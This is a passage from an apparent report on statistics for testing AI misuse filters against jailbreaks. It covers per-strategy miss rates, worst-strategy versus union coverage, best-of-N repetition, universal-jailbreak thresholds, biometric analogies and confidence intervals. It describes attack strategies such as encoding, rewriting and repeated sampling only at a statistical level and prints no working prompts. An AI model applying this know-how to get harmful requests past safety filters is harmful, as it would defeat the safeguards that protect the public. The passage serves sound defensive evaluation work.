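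Counting by account also reflects what the developer does after a flag. Suppose the developer closes an account at the first block, and each request gets past the filter with probability q. The attacker gets an average of q / (1 − q) requests through before losing the account. For strategy E in the previous section, which the filter missed 75% of the time, that is three requests. At the average miss rate of 3%, it is about 0.03. The attacker using E therefore gets almost 100 times as many requests through per account, compared with 25 times as many per attempt. Account closures constrain an attacker less if they can easily open new accounts. A tester who counts only prompts or conversations won't measure the effect of closures.

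### Strategies that the filter has not met

A filter's miss rates on familiar strategies poorly predict its miss rates on new ones, so testers need some strategies that the developer held out of training.

Changing the wording of a familiar attack is a weak version of this test. Timm and colleagues drew most of their techniques from research papers, code repositories and online communities, but usually wrote new prompts based on the same idea. They expected exact copies to work less well because developers patch widely circulated prompts. If they are right, a test made of famous prompts will show a low miss rate even when the filter has learned to recognise only the prompts, not the method behind them. Combining familiar techniques in new ways makes a harder test, and using techniques that were absent from training makes a harder one still. Anthropic's 4.4% comes from held-out techniques,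 so it is more informative than a result on familiar ones.

Developers can estimate a filter's performance on new strategies by training it without one strategy, testing it on that strategy, and repeating this for each of the others. With FAR.AI's 23 core strategies, this would take 23 training runs, which is feasible for a small probe but expensive for a large classifier. The estimate will probably be too optimistic, because strategies on the same list may resemble each other, while attackers have good reason to look for strategies unlike any on the list.

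A strategy also can't stay held out for long, because a developer who finds that an attack works should train the filter against it. The miss rate before that training better indicates how the filter handles unfamiliar attacks, and the rate afterwards shows whether the training worked. Outside testers can't tell which rate they are measuring unless the developer discloses what was in the training data.

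No list includes every strategy, and adding one can raise the worst error rate but never lower it, so the overall worst rate is at least as high as the worst rate on any list. Timm and colleagues describe their list as a working set that isn't meant to be exhaustive. They leave out attacks that repeatedly query a system and adapt to its responses, because running these across so many variants and harmful requests would take too many resources, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. A filter that stopped everything on their list could still be weak against an attacker who keeps querying it and adapting.

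Evaluators could check how complete a list of strategies is by letting people attack the system freely and then sorting the successful attacks by strategy. If 12 of 60 successful attacks matched no strategy on the list, the list would be missing a fifth of what worked. For example, a test built from well-known jailbreaks would have left out the methods that worked best in Anthropic's early bug bounty. Real traffic can also expose gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, although that misuse may not have involved a new kind of attack.

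### How biometric testing handles the same problem

Testers of fingerprint and face recognition have dealt with a similar problem for years. Attackers try to fool sensors with artefacts such as fake fingers, and many systems include detectors for them. The main international standard for testing these detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023).

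The standard groups artefacts into "species", which are sets made by the same method but copying different people's features, such as silicone fingers made from different fingerprints. The detector's miss rate is defined as the share of attacks with one species that it accepts as genuine, so different species cannot be pooled. Another measure gives the miss rate for the most successful species within a given "attack potential" (the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation), which makes it a worst-strategy rate for attackers at that level.

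The ISO/IEC standard defines this measure but neither requires laboratories to publish it nor sets a limit that products must meet. Under the standard, the choice of detector depends on the application's requirements. The standard doesn't cover the security assessment of a whole system.

The standard's introduction gives an example of why the worst species matters. Two systems are each tested on ten species, with 100 presentations of each. The first system detects every attack that uses nine of the species and none that use the tenth, so it misses 10% overall. The second misses 15% of the attacks with each species. ISO/IEC judge the first to be worse for security, because an attacker who learned about the tenth species could get in every time. If something else prevented attackers from using that species, the first system would be better.

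A test of fingerprint sensors shows how far the rates can differ. Goicoechea-Telleria, Fernandez-Saavedra and colleagues (2016), in *An Evaluation of Presentation Attack Detection of Fingerprint Biometric Systems*, applied a draft of the standard to four sensors and ten species of fake finger. They had no access to the detectors inside the sensors, so they measured how often a fake finger matched the real one. When the fakes were made with the owner's cooperation, the optical sensor accepted 10% of attacks overall, but 27% of those with Play-Doh and 33% of those with silicone. The silicone figure comes from only six attempts, so the ranking of the two materials is uncertain.

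The same test contains a physical version of the role-play example. Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues counted fresh Play-Doh and Play-Doh that had dried for 30 minutes as different species. The thermal sensor accepted 3% of the fresh fakes and 11% of the dried ones. The pooled rate would have been less than 5%. Biometric testing defines a species clearly, but the tester still has to decide what counts as a different method of production.

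Several other difficulties resemble those with misuse filters. Testers can't draw a representative sample of species because nobody knows the full range, and ISO/IEC warn that error rates for one set of artefacts can't be assumed to apply to another. A more skilled tester may get a different result with the same species, and even a slight change to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Counts also vary in their unit, since one "presentation" can be a single attempt or a transaction with several attempts.

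The main difference between jailbreaks and fake fingerprints is the effort each attempt takes. ISO/IEC note that variations in age, thickness, moisture and mixture make it easy to define tens of thousands of fingerprint species, but someone still has to make each fake finger and usually has to present it to a sensor by hand. Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues made 456 artefacts and collected 4,672 images. In the first stage of their test alone, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 variants on 40 harmful requests, or 60,000 combinations for each model. Attackers can also try prompts with little effort, and a working prompt can be copied around the world in seconds, whereas another attacker has to make a new fake finger.

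Text techniques also combine more freely than materials do. The standard's idea of reporting the worst rate for a given level of attacker would still be useful for misuse filters, because a novice copying prompts and an expert designing new ones pose different risks. But the idea is hard to apply. Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues found attack potential difficult to measure, and all ten of their attack species fell into the same category, "basic".

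## What "worst case" can mean

"Worst case" can mean the highest miss rate among the attacks tried, as in the biometric measure of the most successful species. It can also mean the share of requests that get past the classifier with at least one attack, the chance of success after many tries, or whether a single jailbreak works on almost everything. These measures can give very different results on the same test.

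### Ten prompts and three strategies

Suppose a tester tries three strategies, X, Y and Z, once each on the same ten harmful prompts.

| Strategy | Prompts that get past the filter | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Y | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |
| Z | 8 | 10% |

The mean of the three miss rates is 33%. The worst-strategy rate is 50%, for strategy Y. Union coverage, the share of prompts that at least one strategy gets past the filter, is 80%, because the filter stops all three strategies only on prompts 9 and 10. If a universal jailbreak has to work on at least 75% of requests, none of the three strategies qualifies.

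Let x_si be 1 if strategy s gets prompt i past the filter and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of prompts.

miss rate of strategy s: m_s = (1/n) × Σ_i x_si

worst-strategy rate = max_s m_s

union coverage = (1/n) × Σ_i max_s x_si

The last two formulas use the same steps in a different order. For the worst-strategy rate, the tester averages each strategy's results over the prompts and then takes the highest average, while for union coverage the tester takes the most successful strategy for each prompt and then averages. Union coverage is therefore never lower than the worst-strategy rate, and it can't exceed the sum of the separate rates. If the separate rates are 40%, 50% and 10%, for example, union coverage could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Calculating it requires the result for every prompt, which most publications leave out.

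The two measures have no agreed names, so researchers often confuse them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that *JailbreakRadar* uses "Top-1" for a rate that allows a different attack on each question, while another well-known paper uses it for the rate of the single best attack. They suggest "Top" for the first and "Best" for the second. They also distinguish a best attack tested on new prompts from one tested on the prompts used in producing it.

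A tester can also report the average of the r highest miss rates. In the example, the worst two strategies average 45%. Setting r to 1 gives the worst-strategy rate, and setting it to the number of strategies gives the ordinary average. This measure depends less on one odd result, but it can hide a real weakness. GPT-5.2's two highest miss rates in BELLS-O are 88.4% and 11.2%, which average 49.8%.

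Older research uses both orders of calculation. Machine-learning researchers report "worst-group accuracy", a model's accuracy on whichever group of examples it handles worst, to find models that do well on average but badly on a minority. Researchers who study images altered to fool a classifier often test several kinds of alteration. They may report the average accuracy over those kinds, or a "union" accuracy that counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every kind. The parallels are imperfect because no adversary chooses the groups in ordinary data. Also, image researchers usually limit how far an attacker may change a picture, but nobody has a comparable limit for rewording a request.

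### Which attacker each figure describes

Someone who picks one of the three strategies at random for each request would succeed 33% of the time on average, which is the mean rate. Someone who uses only Y would succeed 50% of the time, which is the worst-strategy rate. This could be a novice who copied Y from a website, or an expert who compared all three strategies and kept the best. Someone who knows several good strategies, but not which is best, would succeed at about the mean rate for the few strategies the classifier handles worst.

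Union coverage applies to an attacker who tries every strategy on each request until one works, or who already knows which strategy suits which request. Trying strategies in turn triggers blocks. An attacker who uses Y on all ten prompts gets five through and triggers five blocks. Trying X on the remaining five prompts and then Z on the last three brings the total to 18 tries, with eight prompts through and ten blocks. The 80% is therefore the share of prompts a persistent attacker could get through if blocks had no consequences.

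The figures also help a developer decide what to fix. If the developer trains the filter to stop Y completely, the worst-strategy rate falls from 50% to X's 40%, and union coverage falls from 80% to 50%. Stopping X instead lowers union coverage to 60%, because no other strategy gets prompts 1 and 2 through, but leaves the worst-strategy rate at 50%. A developer who tracked only the worst-strategy rate would miss this improvement. Union coverage alone doesn't show which strategy to fix, but the developer can count the prompts that only one strategy gets through: two for X, three for Y and one for Z.

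### Trying more than once

An attacker can also repeat a strategy that rarely works. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, 100 tries give a 63% chance of success, and 392 tries give 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues use the figure of 392 because it comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. The researchers who ran the comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an existing one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. But for the new attack, they generated 392 answers to each prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. For the existing attack, they generated one answer to each prompt after tuning the attack. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison doesn't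 establish which attack is better.

Repeating a plain question can be enough to get a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues put the 160 plain questions from *JailbreakRadar* to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers unusually varied. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer was graded harmful. *JailbreakRadar* had reported 31% for the plain questions with one answer each, and 88% for the strongest of its 17 attacks on the same model. The two teams used different graders, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of a sophisticated attack's apparent success may come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the attack results in *JailbreakRadar* as successes within about 50 tries. The 36% that one attack achieved against all eight defences is therefore probably a share of questions, not of single attempts.

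The formula for k tries assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but real requests differ. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance on each try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries at each request the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of them instead of 63%, and no number of tries will raise the figure above 50%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build these differences into a forecast. They assume that the chances of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. After many tries, N, the expected share of requests with at least one success is approximately

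1 − C × N^(−α)

Here C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so the number of remaining requests falls slowly. The table below uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of the paper's simulations, which give an average chance of about 9% on one try. It compares the result with the simple formula, in which every request has that average chance.

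| Tries per request | Same chance for every request | Chances vary between requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |

Putting an average single-try success rate into the formula can therefore overstate how often persistent attackers would succeed. Single-try rates can also rank attacks in the wrong order. When Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that succeeded less often on one try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. They report that they could use 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, though the paper's introduction gives 1.25. A simple baseline was off by about 12 points.

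Repetition probably works differently against a filter than against a model. A filter that reads only the prompt should give an identical prompt much the same score every time, so resending it unchanged is pointless. A filter that reads the answer gets new text whenever the model writes a new answer, which gives the attacker another chance. Both formulas also leave out the consequences of failed tries, which matter if the developer closes accounts after a block.

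### The best variant, the mean and the union

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how far apart these figures can be for variants of the same attack. Papers that introduce a jailbreak often report its success rate for one configuration, or for a few. Maple and colleagues argue that this omits how typical the result is and how many more requests the other configurations would reach. They propose two additional measures. Union Coverage is the same as in the ten-prompt example, with variants in place of strategies. The Variant Sensitivity Measure, or VSM, compares the best variant with the average one:

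VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

A VSM of 0 means all variants work equally well, and a value near 1 means the best variant works far better than the rest. In the ten-prompt example, the VSM would be (50 − 33.3) / 50, or 0.33.

The experiments used two attacks on 100 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In the first attack, a second language model rewrites the request. This attack had nine configurations, which combined three templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The second attack encodes the request and had 36 configurations, from two settings with six values each. The targets were small open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and a classifier judged their answers.

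| Attack | Model | Mean | Best | Union | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.425 |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.312 |
| Encoding | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Encoding | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.842 |

The best encoding variant succeeded on 81% of the prompts against Mistral-7B, about five times the mean, but failed on 19 prompts where other variants succeeded. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant's success rate was 17%, less than half the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeded, so reporting only the best variant would understate what the whole attack can do.

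For the rewriting attack, the means cover all nine configurations, but the unions in the table cover only the three templates after three rounds. On Mistral-7B, those three configurations have a mean of 59%, compared with 39.7% for all nine, and using their mean would lower the VSM from 0.425 to 0.14. Most of the gap between the mean and the union therefore comes from including versions with fewer rounds, which an attacker would have little reason to prefer unless the number of rounds was limited.

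The encoding attack has the same problem. Fifteen of its 36 configurations never succeeded on Mistral-7B. Removing them would raise the mean from 15.9% to 27.3% and lower the VSM from 0.80 to 0.66, although an attacker would have the same working options. A high VSM is a useful warning that a headline rate isn't typical, but the size of the VSM depends heavily on how many poor variants the tester includes. It also doesn't measure danger, since the encoding attack has almost the same VSM on Qwen3-0.6B as on Llama-3.1-8B, though its best variant succeeds three times as often on Qwen.

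Adding poor variants can't lower the union, so it is the more robust measure in that respect. But every added variant can raise it. Suppose a tester ran 1,500 variants that each succeeded on 0.2% of prompts, independently of one another, and that no prompt was harder than the rest. The union would be about 95%. A union therefore means little without the number of variants tested.

Maple and colleagues plot how the union grows as they add configurations, which partly solves this problem. Their curves start with the best configuration and then follow it with whichever one adds the most new prompts. An attacker who didn't know the results in advance would probably need more tries to reach the same coverage.

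They take the gap between best and union as evidence that the variants are complementary, meaning that different variants succeed on different prompts. This is true of the results, but luck could explain much of it. After one round of rewriting, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of prompts against Mistral-7B. If their successes had been independent, the union would have been 49%, and it was 48%. After three rounds, independence would give 93%, and the union was 88%. If each template had succeeded mainly on prompts that the others failed on, the union would have been higher than under independence. Running the best template three times would show how much of the union comes from variety and how much from extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recommend that new attacks should have to beat plain repetition.

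Maple and colleagues want testers to keep publishing the best rate, with the mean, the VSM and the union beside it. This is their reply to an objection they expect, that the best rate is the right one to publish because it represents what an attacker can do. Authors who have already run many variants to find the best one can calculate the other figures with little extra work. The case for publishing the union is stronger than the case for the VSM, because readers can calculate the VSM from the separate rates but not the union.

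Maple and colleagues attacked the models themselves, so none of these percentages describes a deployed filter. They left out closed frontier models because testing so many variants through a paid interface would be expensive. Their results show that best, mean and union can differ widely, but not by how much they differ for a system with several layers of defence.

### When a jailbreak counts as universal

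Calling a jailbreak universal turns a success rate into a yes-or-no verdict. The tester takes the most successful single attack and checks whether its rate reaches a threshold. The thresholds in use differ:

| Definition | Test questions | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of questions in a domain | 8 | 5 |
| More than five of eight | 8 | 6 |
| All eight | 8 | 8 |
| At least 75% of a domain's requests | 72 | 54 |

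Cunningham and colleagues use the first three definitions in one paper. They take the majority definition from the original work on Constitutional Classifiers. They call an attack that answers more than five of their eight questions a "high-risk vulnerability". Their main claim is that nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final system, meaning an attack that answers all eight. Timm and colleagues use the 75% threshold. More than five of eight means at least six, which is also 75%, so the second and fourth definitions require the same share of successes.

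How Anthropic's systems are judged depends on the choice of threshold. The table gives the number of attacks that paid outside testers found against each one. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attacks answering at least six of eight | Attacks answering all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 1 |
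| Two-stage version | 5 | 0 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 0 |

The final system had no universal jailbreak under the all-eight threshold. Under the majority definition, the one attack that got answers to at least six questions would probably count as universal, and so might any attack that got exactly five, which the paper doesn't count separately. The majority definition also requires an attack to work "consistently", and one successful answer to each question may not show that.

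The ranking of the middle two systems also changes. Testers found attacks that got answers to at least six questions at about the same rate against each system, roughly nine per million attempts. If only attacks that got answers to all eight count, the two-stage version looks better, with none found against it and one against the other. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

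A high threshold makes sense if an attacker needs help with every step of a long process. But the test questions are only a sample, and a particular attacker may need answers to just a few of them. Attackers can also combine strategies. None of the three strategies in the ten-prompt example reaches 75%, but together they get 80% of the prompts through. A developer who found no universal jailbreak in that test could not conclude that an attacker with several partial jailbreaks would fail.

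A yes-or-no verdict also hides changes on either side of the threshold. If the best attack's success rate fell from 95% to 76%, a tester using the 75% threshold would report a universal jailbreak both times. A further fall from 76% to 74% would change the verdict, although it would make almost no difference to an attacker. Publishing the rate avoids this problem and lets readers apply the threshold that suits the harm they are concerned about.

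### The worst strategy in each domain

The choice of domain can change the verdict as much as the choice of threshold does. Suppose prompts 1 to 5 in the example concern biology and prompts 6 to 10 concern cyberattacks.

| Strategy | Biology | Cyberattacks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Y | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Z | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The worst cell of this table is X in biology, at 80%. X is second worst overall, but its biology rate is above the 75% threshold, so the same results now include a universal jailbreak. The worst cell can't be lower than the worst-strategy rate, for the same reason that splitting a strategy can't lower its highest rate. The highest rate in each column (80% for biology and 40% for cyberattacks) is more informative than the single worst cell, because attackers can usually change their strategy more easily than their goal.

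Timm and colleagues score their tests this way, calculating a separate success rate for each combination of variant, model and domain. Most of the universal jailbreaks they found by random search worked in only one of their five domains. If a variant succeeded on 80% of the requests in one domain and none in the other four, its pooled rate would be 16%, and a tester who looked only at pooled rates would probably discard it.

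Reporting results by domain can also show progress that an overall yes-or-no verdict would miss. Using the variants specified by an expert, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more. Both models would have failed on an overall verdict.

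## How certain a rate for one strategy can be

A tester with 1,000 harmful prompts and 50 strategies has only 20 prompts per strategy, or four per strategy in each of five domains, so luck has a large effect on each rate. Many tests start with fewer prompts. According to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, commonly used collections of jailbreak prompts contain only 100 to 500, and some researchers have used as few as 40 of them.

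### The interval around a miss rate

A confidence interval is a range of true miss rates that fit the observed number of misses reasonably well. The true rate is the miss rate a tester would get from an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind. If testers repeatedly drew a new set of prompts and calculated a 95% interval from each set, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

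For x misses in n prompts, the Wilson interval is

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Strategy E in the invented five-strategy test had 15 misses in 20 prompts. The middle of its interval is (15 + 1.92) / (20 + 3.84), or 0.71, and the part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(3.75 + 0.96) / 23.84, or 0.18. The interval therefore runs from 53% to 89%.

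| Strategy | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 400 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| B | 3 of 300 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| C | 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| D | 4 of 80 | 5% | 2.0% to 12% |
| E | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| All | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

Twenty prompts are enough to show that E is the worst of the five strategies, because the lower end of its interval is more than four times the upper end of D's. But E's true rate of getting past the filter could still be anywhere from half of the time to almost nine times in ten.

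Many researchers use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works with thousands of prompts but is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compares it with the Wilson formula for a classifier that catches 88% of 30 items. Expressed as miss rates, the simple interval runs from 0.4% to 24% and the Wilson interval from 4.5% to 28%, so the simple formula makes the classifier look better than the data justify. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They also point out that the simple interval has zero width when every result is the same, so a filter that catches 20 prompts out of 20 would get a miss rate of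 0% with no uncertainty.

A tester who sees no misses can calculate how high the true rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier makes no errors on the prompts tested for one strategy, its true error rate for that strategy could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound on that rate is about 14% for 20 prompts, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answers. The bound is one-sided because only the upper end matters. In *JailbreakRadar*, seven attacks never succeeded against all eight defences combined, but each was tested on 160 questions, so each could still work on almost 2% of similar questions.

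These intervals and bounds account only for chance in which prompts were chosen. They don't cover grading mistakes or prompts of a different kind. Beyer and colleagues warn that the true uncertainty about real-world robustness is probably much greater, because real attacks may not resemble the ones in a test.

### The largest of many noisy rates

A tester who looks for the worst strategy will tend to pick one whose observed miss rate is too high by chance. Suppose a filter misses exactly 5% of attacks with each of 20 strategies, and the tester runs 50 prompts per strategy. On average, the highest of the 20 observed rates would be about 11%, more than twice the true rate. With 500 prompts per strategy, it would be about 7%.

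The ordinary 95% interval doesn't solve this problem. It works for a strategy chosen in advance, but here the tester chose the strategy because its miss rate was high. In about 54% of such tests, the worst-looking strategy has six or more misses. The interval for six misses out of 50 is 5.6% to 24%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

This bias is small when one strategy is much worse than the others, as E is, because luck then has little effect on which one looks worst. The bias matters most when many strategies have similar true rates, and it grows with the number of strategies tested. An incomplete list of strategies biases the worst rate in the other direction, but a tester can't assume the two errors cancel.

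One remedy is to test the worst-looking strategy again on new prompts. The tester runs all 20 strategies, picks the one with the highest miss rate, writes new prompts for it and calculates the rate from those alone. If the true rate is 5%, a re-test with 200 prompts will show 10 misses on average, and 10 misses give an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. The new prompts need new wording as well as new requests, or a quirk in the original wording could affect both results. Timm and colleagues use a similar procedure, following a quick screen with a separate confirmation test.

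The re-test gives an unbiased rate for the selected strategy, but another strategy may have a higher true rate. The tester can reduce this risk by re-testing the five worst strategies instead of only the worst one. Taking the highest of the five new rates would bring back some of the bias, though less than before if each re-test is large.

Another remedy is to widen the intervals so that all of them are likely to contain their true rates. If the results for 20 strategies are independent, the chance that all 20 ordinary 95% intervals do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of intervals. With 20 strategies, each gets a 99.75% interval, for which z is about 3.02 instead of 1.96.

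The interval for 6 misses in 50 then runs from 3.8% to 32%, which includes the true 5%. Corrected for five strategies, E's interval runs from 46% to 91%, still far above the others. These simultaneous intervals require no new prompts, but they are wide. Re-testing is better if the budget allows, because the extra prompts go to the strategies that matter most.

### Pulling small groups towards the mean

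A tester can also use the results for all strategies to improve the estimate for each one. A hierarchical model assumes that the strategies' true rates come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the individual rates. In a simple version, the estimate for one strategy is

(misses + K × overall rate) / (prompts + K)

K is the number of imaginary prompts, missed at the overall rate, that the model adds to each strategy's results. K is large when the strategies' miss rates look similar, which pulls each estimate strongly towards the overall rate, and small when they differ widely. In the example with 20 equal strategies, suppose K is 100 and the overall rate is 5%. The estimate for the strategy with 6 misses in 50 falls from 12% to (6 + 5) / (50 + 100), or 7.3%, which is closer to the true rate.

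The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published software for hierarchical models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend these models in *HiBayES*, particularly when each group has fewer than about 20 results. They argue that a hierarchical model needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all groups at once. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison, reports that hierarchical models gave more stable estimates than three simpler methods when tests of AI agents produced little data.

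Stable estimates can make an exception harder to find. Suppose 19 strategies have 50 prompts each and miss rates near 5%, while the twentieth has 3 misses in 5 prompts. The 19 similar strategies largely determine K. If K is again 100, the estimate for the twentieth falls from 60% to (3 + 5) / (5 + 100), or 7.6%. A filter with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 3 or more of 5 prompts only about once in 900 tries, so the weakness is probably real, but the 7.6% estimate barely shows it.

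The model's assumption that strategies resemble one another is risky when attackers look for one that doesn't. With more data on the exception, such as E's 15 misses in 20, the model would estimate more variation between strategies and pull their rates less towards the mean. A tester can also choose a distribution that allows for occasional extreme rates. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that modelling assumptions give researchers room for choice, but reply that critics can examine assumptions stated openly. For a misuse filter, readers also need the raw counts to see which strategies' rates the model has pulled far towards the mean.

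Hierarchical models may be more useful for describing all strategies together. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses one to estimate, from few trials, how much a system's performance varies between prompt templates. The same method could show whether a filter's miss rates differ widely between strategies, even when there is too little data to identify the worst one.

### Prompts made from one template

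All the intervals so far assume that each prompt provides independent evidence. Testers often break this assumption by writing a few templates and inserting many harmful requests into each. The filter may then catch or miss all the requests in a template together, depending on whether it recognises the template. In the extreme case, 20 prompts from one template provide no more evidence than one prompt would.

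Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to statistics for language model tests, recommends clustered standard errors for this problem. The tester starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for prompts from the same cluster, such as a template:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The score s_i is 1 if the filter misses prompt i and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different prompts from the same template. If the filter tends to treat such prompts alike, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that clustering made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a set of maths questions translated into several languages, and 3 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

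Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of templates by giving maths problems to a small language model. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, scores varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points and the intervals contained the true score 51% of the time.

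For m prompts per template, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how similar results are within a template, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates. With ten prompts per template, that gives a design effect of 7.7, so 100 prompts provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. For programming tasks from the same software project, the typical ρ was only about 0.04.

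Jailbreak templates may not have the same ρ as maths templates, but a high value is plausible for filters that recognise the form of an attack. If E's 20 prompts came from four templates and ρ were 0.74, they would carry about as much information as five independent prompts, and E's interval would widen from 53–89% to roughly 34–95%. With the same ρ, zero misses in 300 prompts from ten templates would be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 20%, compared with 1% if the prompts were independent. These figures are rough, and Anglin's simulations suggest that accurate intervals for clustered data need a further adjustment when there are few clusters.

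ρ also can't be estimated from a test without any misses. All the results are identical, so Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero. Even with some misses, a handful of templates gives little information about how much templates differ. Qiu estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole templates at random from the test set. With ten templates, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.

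Taking ρ from a separate set of earlier results worked better. Intervals widened this way contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the maths tests with repeated templates. Coverage fell as low as 76% for the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, so testers who measure what a persistent attacker can achieve have reason to be especially cautious with their intervals.

Some jailbreak researchers already account for clustering. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests whether a monitor catches attacks that an existing filter lets through. One monitor raised the share of attacks intercepted by 7.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 11.8 points. The test included 1,729 successful attacks from ten sources, and the researchers kept each source together when calculating the interval. If they had treated the attacks as independent, the interval would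 have been only about ±1.2 points.

It is usually better to spend a budget on more templates than on more requests per template. Miller suggests publishing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. For a filter, that would mean reporting "300 prompts from 60 templates" instead of "300 prompts".

### How many prompts a tester needs

The number of prompts a tester needs depends on what they want to show. The figures in the table are for independent prompts and a 95% confidence level for each strategy, except where the table gives a different level.

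| Aim | Prompts per strategy | Total for 50 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one miss if the true rate is 20% (about 99% chance) | 20 | 1,000 |
| Show a rate below 5%, with no misses | 59 | 2,950 |
| Show a rate below 1%, with no misses | 299 | 14,950 |
| Show a rate below 1%, with one miss | 473 | 23,650 |
| Show a rate below 1%, with no misses and 99.9% confidence | 688 | 34,400 |

Ruling out a small weakness takes many more prompts than finding a large one. A developer with 1,000 prompts can check 50 strategies for serious failures using 20 prompts each, but 20 prompts are too few to show that a strategy's miss rate is below 1%.

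A developer who sees no misses in 299 prompts for each of the 50 strategies can claim that all 50 rates are below 1%, without correcting for the number of strategies. If any strategy had a true rate of 1% or more, the chance of seeing no misses for that strategy would be at most 5%. If some strategies fail and the developer wants to name those that passed, a correction is necessary, because each of the 50 had its own chance of passing by luck. The 688 prompts in the last row include this correction.

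A good filter can easily fail such a test. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 prompts. At 0.1%, the chance is 74% for one strategy but practically zero for all 50. To give a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% about an 80% chance of passing, the tester would need roughly 1,950 prompts per strategy and have to allow up to 12 misses. For 50 strategies, that is almost 100,000 prompts.

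A developer can feasibly run 14,950 prompts, since Timm and colleagues ran about four times as many on each model in their first stage. The tester can reuse the same 299 requests with every strategy, although many public collections have fewer than 299 distinct requests in one domain. Checking the results may take more work. At two minutes per prompt, a person would need about 500 hours.

Attacks that search for a new wording for each request need more answers from the target model. Beyer and colleagues note that one of the more efficient methods needs up to 60 per request. If all 50 strategies worked this way, the test would take up to 900,000 answers.

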